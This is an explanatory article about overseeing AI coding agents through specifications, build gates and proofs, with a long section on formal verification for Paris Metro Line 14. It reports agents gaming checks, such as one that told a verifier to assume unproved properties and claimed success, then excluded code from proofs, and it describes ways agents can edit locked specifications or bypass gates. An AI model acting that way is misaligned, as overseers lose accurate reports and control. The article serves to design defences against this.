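# Specification-first workflows as a way to oversee autonomous coding agents

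## Why people would check a specification instead of the code

In a specification-first workflow, people agree on a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, before an AI system writes the program. A machine then checks the program against the specification. It can do this with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs, or with a mathematical proof. People still decide what the software should do, but they read less of the code, or none of it.

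Coding agents are AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, plan the work, then write, run and revise code until the request appears to be met, with little human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People responsible for such software need to oversee the agents, which means finding out what they have produced and rejecting or correcting it in time. The traditional way to do this is to read the code.

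### Why reading the code no longer suffices

Most teams rely on code review, in which a programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the shared program. This works as long as people can read code about as fast as their colleagues write it, but agents have sped up the writing. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines.

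Two studies found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote more than the amount of work they finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It estimates that developers who adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but put out only 1.3 times as many releases. It attributes the gap to stages done by humans, such as review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used internal records from 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines. This increase is probably smaller because the average includes people who hardly used the tools. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%.

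People still review code written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, and a human reviewer on only about 16%. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing roughly 30% of each kind. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human pull requests. The reviews are less thorough, though. Agent pull requests are merged several times faster and get less discussion per changed line, and in 40% of cases the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests.

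Someone usually reviews the code, but it is less certain how much that person understands. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells automated code review paid for the survey.

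Tests are the other everyday safeguard, and agents write plenty of them. Some are poor. In a case from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the evaluators replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with an instruction to return zero, and the tests GPT-5.4 had written for the function still passed. On average, though, agents' tests scored higher than human tests in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), at 0.65 to 0.75 against 0.54. The measure was mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. But a mutation score treats the existing code as correct, so it can't show whether an agent has misread the request, written code to fit the misreading, and then written tests to fit the code.

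Agents often write code that passes their own tests but fails tests they haven't seen. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in stages, and hid from them a set of tests taken from the projects' own histories. When an agent stopped with its own tests passing, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. The rate across all stages, regardless of the agent's own test results, was 50.4%, about two percentage points lower.

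Other agents could review the code instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes this for routine changes and reserves human approval for high-risk ones. Anthropic calculates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But when Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to judge finished implementations, half of them wrong, the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. An agent reviewer may be useful as an extra check, but it is a poor final one.

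In the same experiments, agents working alone completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains in which each of twenty requests built on the one before. Only 39% of chains had no failures along the way, close to the 36% expected if each of the twenty requests had an independent 5% chance of failing (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36). Cuadron and Gupta then added the bare message "verification failed" after each failed request and gave the agent one chance to repair its work. Completion rose from 51% to 59%. The message was based on tests that the projects' human developers had written, which the agent could neither see nor rewrite.

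### A bank withdrawal as a contract

A specification is a general standard of this kind. It describes what software must do, separately from the code that does it. For example, here is a prose specification for withdrawing money from a bank account. A customer may withdraw any positive amount up to the account's balance. The withdrawal reduces the balance by exactly that amount and changes no other account. No account may ever be overdrawn.

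The limit on the amount is a precondition, something that must hold before the code runs. Whichever part of the program calls for the withdrawal has to make sure of it, for instance by turning away a customer who asks for too much. The rule about balances afterwards is a postcondition, which the code guarantees when it finishes, provided that the precondition held. The ban on overdrafts is an invariant: it must hold in every state the system can reach, whatever mixture of deposits, transfers and withdrawals led there. Programmers call a set of such conditions a contract, and in a notation close to that of several verification tools this one reads:

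```
invariant  for every account a:        balance[a] >= 0

withdraw(account, amount)
  requires amount > 0
  requires amount <= balance[account]
  ensures  balance[account] = old(balance[account]) - amount
  ensures  for every other account b:  balance[b] = old(balance[b])
```

Here `requires` marks a precondition, `ensures` a postcondition, and `old` the value before the withdrawal. Without the last line, a program could also debit a neighbour's account and still meet the contract. This is a formal specification because every line has an exact mathematical meaning, so a program called a verifier can check code against it mechanically. Most specifications that people now give to agents are in ordinary prose, a practice the industry calls spec-driven development. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that a machine cannot check those in the same way.

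Suppose the agent's code for the withdrawal is one instruction that subtracts the amount from the balance. A test checks particular numbers, such as whether withdrawing 30 from 100 leaves 70. If balances and amounts are 64-bit numbers, there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and no set of tests will try more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers all of them at once because it doesn't depend on particular values. If *b* is the old balance and *x* is the amount, the precondition gives *x* ≤ *b*, so *b* − *x* is at least zero. The code doesn't change the other accounts, which were already at least zero, so the invariant still holds.

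If the agent adds a fee of 2 on withdrawals above 10,000, the test with 30 still passes, as does every other test below the threshold. The proof fails because *b* − *x* − 2 does not equal *b* − *x*. Lahiri also describes an option between tests and proofs, run-time checks, in which the program evaluates the contract each time it runs. These also catch the fee, but only when a customer tries to withdraw more than 10,000.

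Suppose instead that the bank had wanted a daily limit of 500 and nobody put it in the contract. The original code would still meet the contract and the proof would still be correct, but the software would be wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the code meets the specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification is what people want. A machine can do the first, but Lahiri argues that only the user has the authority to settle the second. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both, and code can be proved correct for either reading once someone has written it down. Expert work can have the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and a verifier proved. An encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, still had a defect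 because its specification did not match the published standard.

### The claim and its five conditions

The strongest case for specification-first oversight is that people need only decide whether a specification is what they want, provided it is short enough to read, clear enough to judge and binding on the agent. A machine can check the code against it for every input, each time the agent rewrites the code. The code then becomes like the machine instructions a compiler produces from source code, which hardly anyone reads. Parts of this approach are much older than agents. Railway engineers have long used refinement, in which they replace an abstract description step by step with more concrete ones that allow nothing the abstract one forbids.

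In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) takes nearly this position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a new coding agent from a 926-word description, and the new agent then rebuilt itself from the same description. Monperrus concludes that reviewers should audit the description, which takes one engineer under five minutes, rather than every line of the generated code. The experiment is stronger evidence that this approach saves effort than that it is safe, because the description was in ordinary English and was compared with the two resulting programs by hand.

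A specification can be longer than the code it covers. The withdrawal contract is several times longer than the single instruction it governs, and anyone could have read that instruction. Checking the specification saves effort only when a brief statement covers a lot of code. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online banking system whose generated code nobody read line by line. Confidence in it rested partly on an invariant that the system neither creates nor destroys money. When the system grew from one-time to scheduled operations, the code expanded substantially, but the invariant and its proof did not change. This is one case study, and its evidence that the programs behaved correctly came largely from inspecting simulation output.

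The claim holds only if five things are true: people can judge the specification, the agent cannot change or evade it, the check is sound, the properties that matter can be stated, and the effort and expense are acceptable. Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, as the withdrawal shows.

The missing daily limit is a failure of judgement, because somebody read and approved the contract without noticing the omission. The risk grows when agents also draft the specifications, as they did in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which agents built programs to check the answers of other software. The paper's summary is that zero trust "moves trust; it does not remove it". The project's reviewers found real defects in the specifications, and some in the published standards behind them.

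A well-judged contract is no use if the agent can get around it. An agent with permission to edit the file can delete the line that its code fails to meet. It can also route withdrawals through a second function that has no contract, so the proof of the first function no longer covers them. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) is a prototype in which people review intent while a verifier checks the code. It starts from this weakness in ordinary written plans, where a coding agent may depart from the plan without anything flagging it.

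A check is sound if it never passes code that breaks the specification when run. The proof above relies on an unstated assumption that withdrawals happen one at a time. If two cash machines both read a balance of 100 before either subtracts 80, they can pay out 160 in total, yet a verifier that makes the same assumption will have approved the code.

A contract that describes balances before and after a withdrawal can't express everything a bank cares about, such as whether customers understand the withdrawal screen or whether the agent copied the customer list somewhere while it was working. GitHub Next uses tests for parts that its proofs cannot cover, such as third-party cryptography libraries, but some concerns are hard to test too.

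Writing and maintaining specifications can take too much work to be practical, even where the method otherwise succeeds. GitHub Next says that proofs used to be many times larger than the code and took years to develop. Agents now do much of that work, but people still have to debate the daily withdrawal limit, write down what they decide and revisit it when the bank's policy changes. A bank might have a flawless contract for withdrawals but lack the resources to produce one for each of the thousands of other functions in its software.

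## The workflow step by step

Suppose the bank notices that its withdrawal contract has no daily limit and asks a coding agent to add one, so that customers can withdraw at most 500 a day. In a specification-first workflow, this small change goes through eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intent | What the bank wants, in plain language | A request | The manager responsible for accounts |
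| Question and draft | The request and the existing code | Recorded decisions and a draft specification | The people who must answer the questions |
| Approve | The draft | A specification with named approvers | Any required reviewer |
| Lock | The approved specification | A version the agent cannot change | Whoever controls the build |
| Implement | The locked specification and a list of files the agent may change | Code, sometimes with a proof | The agent, by stopping to ask |
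| Check | The code and the locked specification | A pass, or an example of a failure | The automatic checks |
| Report | The results of all checks | A list of proved, tested and assumed properties | The person who merges the change |
| Resolve conflicts | A contradiction or gap | A new decision, which goes back for approval | The same reviewers |

GitHub Next's PDD Kit, developed with Microsoft Research and published in November 2026, covers most of these steps. Other projects have worked out individual steps in more detail.

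### From a request to an approved specification

PDD Kit starts by reading the existing code and giving the team decision cards, which are questions about anything the request doesn't specify. For the withdrawal limit, one card might cover whether a day means a calendar day or any 24-hour period. With calendar days, a customer can withdraw 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. Other cards might cover whether transfers count towards the limit and who can raise it.

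The team's answers go into an intent artifact, which GitHub Next describes as a bridge between what people meant and the formal specification. Its entries are in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." PDD Kit then translates whatever it can into contracts for Verus, a verifier that checks programs in the Rust language as they compile. If the bank chooses calendar days and leaves transfers out, the new lines might look like this in simplified notation:

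```
invariant  for every account a and day d:  withdrawn[a, d] <= 500

withdraw(account, amount)
  requires withdrawn[account, today] + amount <= 500
  ensures  withdrawn[account, today] = old(withdrawn[account, today]) + amount
```

The translation introduced a mistake. The bank wanted a limit for each customer, but these lines set one for each account, so a customer with two accounts can withdraw 1,000. Code that follows these lines exactly will still pass the proof.

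A model that writes its own specification may also choose properties too weak to matter, which GitHub Next calls "vibe verification". For example, it might prove only that a withdrawal never increases the balance, which is also true of a program that deducts twice the requested amount.

Two reviewers must approve the plan before PDD Kit moves on to the proof. They review the intent in plain language, so they don't need to know formal methods. This lets more people take part, but they may not notice mistakes in the translated contract. PDD Kit later has a language model look for gaps, which may catch some of them.

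Even a plan in plain language can be hard to review. Cieślak and Appleton (2026) complain in *Chopin* that most planning tools present a finished plan, which may be 3,000 words long, and ask for a yes or no. Someone who has answered 37 questions along the way still can't be sure that the plan reflects all the answers. Cieślak and Appleton designed Chopin, the planning environment in which PDD Kit runs, so that a whole team can work on a plan together.

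Reviewers can also decide in advance what evidence they will accept. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a Verification Contract, which lists precise claims for each requirement and the tests or proofs that must support them. People approve the contract before any code exists, and any unanswered questions stay listed in it. The bank could require a proof that the daily total never exceeds 500 and a test in which two cash machines pay out at the same moment.

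### Who may change what

After approval, the bank needs to stop the agent from editing the specification to suit its code. Monperrus recommends keeping the specification on the main branch, the official shared version of a project, and fully reviewing every change. A build gate, an automatic check that can refuse a change, compares the code with the specification.

The gate has to run somewhere the agent doesn't control. Many projects run checks on the programmer's machine before saving each set of changes, and an agent working there may be able to skip them. Tessl's *Intent Integrity Kit* therefore repeats its check of approved test assertions in the central build. A common way to detect tampering is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and later check that the current text still produces the same code. This fails if the agent can also replace the stored hash.

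An agent can get around a locked contract by changing how the verifier treats it. In the project behind *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent that couldn't prove some properties told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof. The project couldn't ban all exclusions because some code, such as the handling of network connections, had to stay outside the proof. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a guide to working with agents in the F* proof language, suggests using a setting that rejects any unproved assumption and checking whether the agent has changed the definitions it started with.

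Sion and April divide the work between a building agent, a checking agent and people. The checking agent writes tests from the specification before it sees the code, and then freezes them. The building agent never sees these tests, because it could write code to fit them. When a test fails, the building agent receives only an example of the failure, such as a series of withdrawals that adds up to 600. The checking agent doesn't repair the code, since it would then be judging its own work. Standards for critical software, including aircraft software, have long required this kind of independence. People approve the Verification Contract and decide whether to release the software.

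In an experiment with 46 planted faults, a checking agent that started without the builder's conversation or code found more faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another company did not improve the results further. The checking agents worked directly from the specification, so the experiment did not test whether Verification Contracts help.

Under these rules, the bank's agent could edit the withdrawal code and its own tests. It could read the specification but not edit it, and it could not edit the frozen tests or the build gate. Changing the gate would need the same approval as changing the specification, because switching off a check has the same effect as deleting the line it enforces.

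### Implementation, checks and the report

The bank can also limit which parts of the program the agent may change. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents build operating systems, a plan lists the files, functions and dependencies that the agent may change. Such a list could stop the bank's agent from adding a second withdrawal function in another file. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that runs each time someone saves a set of changes. It checks whether every file belongs to a part of the specification and whether parts marked as finished have test results. The tool would catch a file nobody had specified, but not a wrong calculation in a permitted file.

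Verus can catch the wrong calculation. If the proof fails, Verus shows where, and the agent can revise the code and try again. But some things have to be taken on trust. The withdrawal contract refers to `today`, and no proof about the withdrawal code can show that the server's clock is right. PDD Kit marks a trusted boundary around the parts it can't prove and tests them instead. The bank might test withdrawals just before and just after midnight.

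Agents can write proofs far too long for people to read. This is acceptable if a small, reliable program checks the proofs against a specification that people have approved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, and the core of the proof assistant Lean checked them. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves.

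When the checks finish, PDD Kit attaches receipts to the pull request, with each result labeled as resting on proof or on tests. Sion and April give a more detailed sample report. It marks one requirement, that users can read only their own documents, as verified. It marks another, that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction, as violated and gives the steps that produced two transactions. It lists simultaneous retries on different servers as not verified because the test environment doesn't model them. Sion and April leave out an overall score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number.

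A report can mislead if it calls a component proved without saying which property was proved. One agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The software passed every proof, but the proofs showed only that it had no run-time errors such as overflows. The agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The mistake was discovered when the software couldn't exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

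In its own small trial of PDD Kit, GitHub Next verified the login logic of a demonstration shop, according to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft Research's announcement. The verification exposed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed the intent without reading the generated code line by line. Login rules are fairly easy to state precisely, so the trial provides little evidence about software with vaguer requirements.

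### When requirements conflict

Suppose an older rule requires the bank to give a customer who closes an account the whole balance in cash the same day. If the account holds 2,000 and the daily limit is 500, no program can satisfy both rules. An agent told to finish the task might exempt closures from the limit without telling anyone. PDD Kit instead returns contradictions to the team as new decisions. The bank could exempt closures, pay by transfer or spread the payment over four days. The reviewers would then approve the new version before the agent continued.

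The agent therefore needs a way to stop without finishing. In the Spec Growth Engine, agents decide after each round whether they have met the goal, should continue, or need to wait for a person. Sion and April limit the number of repair attempts and report whatever still fails.

Contradictory requirements can be hard to detect. A proof may fail because the requirements conflict, the code is wrong, or the verifier isn't powerful enough. If the preconditions contradict each other, the proof succeeds whatever the code does, because no input can satisfy them all.

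*SpecGuard* (2026) checks for conflicts between a task description and its tests before a coding agent starts work. One agent writes an executable specification from the description and the existing code without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into the same formal language and is told not to correct them. Lean then checks whether the specification fails at least one test. If it does, a coding agent could pass that test only by departing from the specification. The generated specification may not match the description, so people still have to decide what to change.

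Old checks can remain in place after people make a new decision. *Spec-Driven Development* (Eisele, 2026) describes a shopping-cart policy that changed from 30 to 90 days in the design. The old tests still passed and every requirement was still linked to its tests, but none checked the new period. Similarly, if the bank later raised its withdrawal limit to 1,000, a test that withdraws 400 would pass under both the old and new limits.

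### Workflows written in prose

The best-known tools for spec-driven development rely on prose and have fewer ways to stop an agent. In GitHub's Spec Kit, a person describes what to build, and the agent writes a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks before it writes code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* tells developers to review each document before continuing. GitHub also provides checklists and an analysis that compares the documents. Piskala's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes similar stages for requirements, design and tasks in Amazon's Kiro.

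OpenSpec also records what people want, but another tool has to enforce it. SpecFact's *Intent-Driven Development* describes pairing OpenSpec with SpecFact, which collects evidence that the code satisfies the recorded intent and blocks the build if it doesn't.

For the withdrawal limit, any of these prose tools could raise the same questions about midnight and multiple accounts. The difference comes after approval, when an agent might write code that resets the daily total at each login, along with tests that never cover a second login. The written plan would not make the build fail. GitHub calls its specifications executable because an agent can turn them into code. But Piskala notes that agents can produce different outputs from the same specification, so the prose doesn't determine the program's behaviour the way source code does.

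The meaning of "spec-driven development" was still changing when Böckeler (2025) compared Spec Kit, Kiro and a third tool, Tessl, in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. Piskala distinguishes three forms. Some teams use a specification to guide the first version of the code and then let it go out of date. Others keep it up to date and use tests to catch places where the code differs from it. In the most ambitious form, which Tessl is pursuing, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code after each change. This stops people from changing the code alone, but if the specification is in prose, the agent may misread it each time it regenerates the code.

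### From prose to proof

Ways of enforcing a specification can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest is to write the requirement, here the 500 limit, as a sentence in a document. Prose can express almost any requirement, but a person or another agent has to notice when one is violated.

Example tests can catch some violations automatically. A test might withdraw 400, try to withdraw another 200 and check that the second withdrawal is refused. This would catch code that omits the limit, but not code that wrongly refuses a withdrawal of exactly 500 or never resets the total at midnight.

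Property-based tests state a general rule and generate many inputs to try to break it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, distinguishes these rules, which define what must not happen, from example tests, which define what should. For the bank, the rule would be that withdrawals from an account never total more than 500 in a day. Property-based tests miss bugs that depend on something the generator doesn't vary. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, used 1,000 stock levels to test the rule that a shop's stock must never fall below zero. The arithmetic was right, but in a simple version of the program two customers could still both reserve the last item, just as two cash machines can overdraw one account. Eisele reproduced the bug with a test that made both requests read the stock before either reduced it.

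Contracts checked at run time apply to every real withdrawal, including cases no tester considered. They can reject calls from unverified parts of the program. But they find a mistake only when it is about to affect a customer, and the bank then has to decide what the customer sees. They can also miss the problem with two cash machines, because each machine's check may pass on its own.

Model checking can find that problem before anyone writes the code. A model checker takes a simplified description of the design and explores every order in which its steps can happen. With two cash machines, it would reach a state in which both have read a daily total of zero and each pays out 500. Brooker (2026), in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, used the method on a lock client, software that lets only one program at a time use a shared resource. The search covered 10,198,126 states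 even though the model had only two clients and a few steps. Such a search doesn't cover larger systems or examine the code. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, gives the example of TLA+, a modelling language that can check a protocol's design but not whether a Rust program follows it.

A proof of the code can close that gap. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, used a tool to translate the core of the Rust program into Lean, then proved that it doesn't crash and that its main timing logic is correct. Another proof linked the translated code to the model, so some results about the design also applied to the code. But a useless program can also meet its specification. Eisele points out that stock would never fall below zero if the program refused every reservation. The bank's limit would hold if nobody could withdraw anything, so the specification must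 also require permitted withdrawals to succeed.

Brooker used most of the methods together because each misses different mistakes. Simulations forced 15 rare events to occur, and deliberate faults tested whether the checks would fail when they should. Brooker read none of the implementation but predicts that it will have fewer bugs for its size than any other code from a 30-year career. Brooker wouldn't apply such a high standard to most business software.

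### Evidence files for what a machine cannot check

Some requirements are hard to express as a test or a formula. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. "Prominently" has no mathematical definition, but an agent can often judge it well enough to catch many failures. Matsakis has the agent write an evidence file that records its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, such as functions and tests. The build gate checks only that the file exists and that the recorded inputs are still accurate, not the quality of the reasoning.

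The bank might require its refusal message to explain clearly how much more the customer can withdraw that day. The evidence file would list the message and the function that calculates the remaining amount. If someone rewrote the message, the build would fail until an agent had considered the requirement again. Other agents can reread old evidence files even when nothing has changed. Matsakis expects them to find more mistakes as agents improve, and calls this a "correctness ratchet".

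Matsakis built a small tool called Habeas Codicem to try this out. If someone has labelled a function or test as part of a requirement, the agent has to include it in the evidence. The tool also tells agents to ask a person before they edit a requirement, but an agent could ignore that instruction. An agent could also write a persuasive explanation of why a confusing message is clear, and the build gate would accept it.

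## Refinement and proof in railway software

Railway engineers were proving code against formal specifications long before coding agents existed. Their best-known project is Line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Matra Transport International built the control system and developed its safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into a program through a series of small steps and prove each step correct. The method imposed stricter rules than almost any current agent workflow does.

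Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B method in the 1980s. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (Burdy, Déharbe and Prun, 2017) describes it as two linked activities, writing formal texts and proving them. Engineers write the specification, the intermediate designs and the final program in one mathematical language. The tool Atelier B then generates proof obligations, which are the statements that must be true for each step to count as correct, and tries to prove them.

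### A track section as an abstract machine

One job of signalling software is to keep two trains off the same section of track. Suppose a line has *n* sections and *T* trains, both numbered from 1. In B, the specification is an abstract machine, which has a state, an invariant and some operations. In simplified notation:

```
MACHINE Track
  VARIABLE   on        on(s) is the set of trains in section s
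  INVARIANT  for every section s:  on(s) ⊆ 1..T  and  card(on(s)) ≤ 1
  INITIALLY  on(s) := {}  for every section s

  enter(t, s)
    PRE   t ∈ 1..T  and  s ∈ 1..n  and  on(s) = {}
    THEN  on(s) := on(s) ∪ {t}

  leave(t, s)
    PRE   s ∈ 1..n  and  t ∈ on(s)
    THEN  on(s) := on(s) − {t}
```

Here `card` is the number of elements in a set, so the invariant allows at most one train in each section. Atelier B generates one obligation for the starting state and one for each operation:

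```
[Init] I
I and P  ⇒  [S] I
```

*I* is the invariant, *P* is an operation's precondition and *S* is what the operation does. The expression [*S*] *I* means that *I* is certain to hold after *S* runs. So the starting state must satisfy the invariant, and any operation that begins in a state satisfying the invariant and its own precondition must end in a state that satisfies the invariant. If both conditions hold, no sequence of operations can break the invariant.

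For an assignment, the tool finds [*S*] *I* by putting the new value in place of the old one. For `enter`, this gives card(on(s) ∪ {t}) ≤ 1. The precondition requires on(s) to be empty, so the new set is {t}, which has one element, and the other sections don't change. If the engineer had forgotten to require an empty section, the tool could assume only card(on(s)) ≤ 1, which would allow train 7 to enter a section that already held train 4. The proof would then fail before anyone had written any code.

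### Refining the set to an array

A signalling computer does not use mathematical sets, so the next step replaces them with an array with one number for each section. Zero means the section is empty, and any other number identifies the train in it.

```
REFINEMENT TrackArray
  VARIABLE   slot      an array of n whole numbers from 0 to T
  INVARIANT  for every section s:
               slot(s) = 0  ⇒  on(s) = {}
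               slot(s) > 0  ⇒  on(s) = {slot(s)}
  INITIALLY  slot(s) := 0  for every section s

  enter(t, s)  =  slot(s) := t
  leave(t, s)  =  slot(s) := 0
```

The invariant here is a gluing invariant, which states how the new variables correspond to the old ones. The main obligation for a refined operation, leaving out hypotheses about constants and other components, is:

```
I and J and P  ⇒  Q and [T] ¬[S] ¬J
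```

*J* is the gluing invariant, *S* is the abstract operation, and *Q* and *T* are the precondition and body of the concrete one. (This *T* is not the number of trains.) [*S*] ¬*J* means that every way of running *S* ends with the two descriptions not matching, so its negation, ¬[*S*] ¬*J*, means that at least one way ends with them matching. Whatever the concrete operation does, then, the abstract operation could have done something that matches. The concrete operation must also accept every call that the abstract one accepts.

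For `enter`, the concrete step sets slot(s) to *t* and the abstract step makes on(s) equal to {t}, as the gluing invariant requires. If a programmer had instead set slot(s) to 1 to mean "occupied", the obligation would require proving that *t* = 1, which is false for every train except train 1.

The words "at least one" matter when a specification leaves a choice open. For example, an operation might allow an arriving train to be sent to any free section, while the program always picks the lowest-numbered one. The program is still a correct refinement, although it can leak secrets through how it makes such choices.

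The line `slot(s) := t` doesn't check whether the section is free. If another part of the program called the operation for an occupied section, the new number would overwrite the old one, and the software would no longer record that the first train was there. Wherever one component calls another, B therefore generates an obligation to prove that the precondition holds.

Engineers can refine a machine many times, proving each version only against the one before, and the final version then satisfies the original specification. According to *Teaching and Training Formalization* (2023), the final version must be written in B0, the subset of B for implementations. B0 has only what an ordinary program can do, such as assignments, conditions, arrays and loops, so it excludes sets and open choices. For every loop, the engineer supplies an invariant and, to prove that the loop ends, a whole number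 that falls on each pass without dropping below zero. A code generator then translates B0 into a language such as Ada or C.

### From SACEM to Line 14

RATP, the Paris public transport operator, first used formal proof on software that was already finished. The software was for SACEM, a train protection system for the suburban line RER A. SACEM's development began in 1977, and its application software ran to over 60,000 lines of Modula-2. Bonvoisin (2016) reports in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that trial runs on the track revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned validation had ended. RATP turned to a group of experts that included Abrial. Without tools for the work, they proved assertions about what the code guaranteed, wrote a formal specification for the existing code, and matched the assertions to it by hand. They found more than ten unsafe scenarios. According to Bonvoisin,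 RATP detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM over the following 26 years of operation.

RATP wanted the specification to come first for Line 14. In 1993 it began paying to turn a prototype from the train maker Alsthom into an industrial tool, Atelier B, and in 1995 it required Matra to use the B method. Lecomte's *The Big Picture* puts the cost of the tool programme at €3 million over five years. Lecomte works at ClearSy, the French company that develops Atelier B.

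The engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete, either in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or service. The safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification.

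RATP also had to decide whether to trust the prover. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) describes how outside experts examined it. Engineers built a second prover to check most of the first one's mathematical rules, and a committee proved the rest by hand. The engineers then wrote a third, very small prover to check the second. For a time, RATP had about as many people checking the process and documents as its contractor had writing software.

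In 2001 the European railway software standard EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods for the two highest of its four safety levels, but it also accepted software that engineers had only tested. Procurement rules prevented RATP from demanding B in its tenders, so it asked for B or another method with "equivalent proving capacity", and some suppliers chose tools that generate code from a model without proving it. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a newer standard, EN 50716, has since been adopted.

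### How much of the proof was automatic

People usually quote 83% as the share of proof obligations that the B tool proves automatically. Lecomte and colleagues give this figure for a typical train pilot, the on-board software that applies the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. Leuschel, in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, gives the same figure for Line 14, but Lecomte and colleagues list Line 14 separately and without a percentage, so the figure is less certain for that line. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives sizes for the software that controls sections of the airport shuttle at Roissy.

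| System | Lines of B | Lines of safety code in Ada | Proof obligations | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 14 | over 110,000 | 86,000 | – | 83% (Leuschel only) |
| Typical train pilot (Lecomte and colleagues) | about 101,000 | – | 23,000 | 83% |
| Roissy shuttle, section control (CLEARSY) | 256,653 | 186,440 | 62,056 | – |
| A large train controller (Burdy and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 300,000 | 160,000 | most |

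The remaining 17% for the typical pilot came to about 3,900 obligations, and engineers had to guide the prover through each one. They also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help it. A machine proved 85% of those rules, and people proved the other 450 or so by hand. A single false rule could have invalidated the whole proof, so a third party reviewed the manual proofs.

Other projects needed less human help. In a mailing-list post, *Scalability of Formal Methods*, Mentre (2014) reports that engineers proved between 3.3% and 8.1% of obligations interactively, or 1,400 to 2,200 of them, and left none unproved. An obligation can be hard to prove automatically even when the reason it holds is simple. In the large controller that Burdy and colleagues describe, each obligation had about 2,000 hypotheses on average, most of them irrelevant, and the prover could fail to find the relevant ones.

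### How good the evidence is

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the method. RATP paid for Atelier B, ClearSy sells services based on it, and Matra developed Line 14. No one built a second Line 14 with conventional methods for comparison. The careful system design and the extra reviewers may explain some of the success credited to the proofs, and Lecomte attributes part of it to the effort spent on the system as a whole.

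The wider literature has the same weakness. *Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) classified 328 studies published between 1989 and 2020. Of these, 41% relied on examples and 38% on experience reports, while only 1.5% (about five) were full case studies. Industry took part in 24%. Ferrari and ter Beek call for controlled experiments. The European project 4SECURail has studied the separate question of cost.

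RATP's later work provides better evidence that proof finds faults that tests miss. In 2010 its engineers began proving safety properties of software that suppliers had already written and validated. They translated the supplier's code into a formal model, added RATP's own safety requirements and its assumptions about the surroundings, and ran a proof engine that returned either a proof or a counterexample. Bonvoisin reports that they found unsafe bugs every time they used the method, and fixed them before the software went into service. RATP is still judging its own method, but this time the same software had gone through both kinds of checking.

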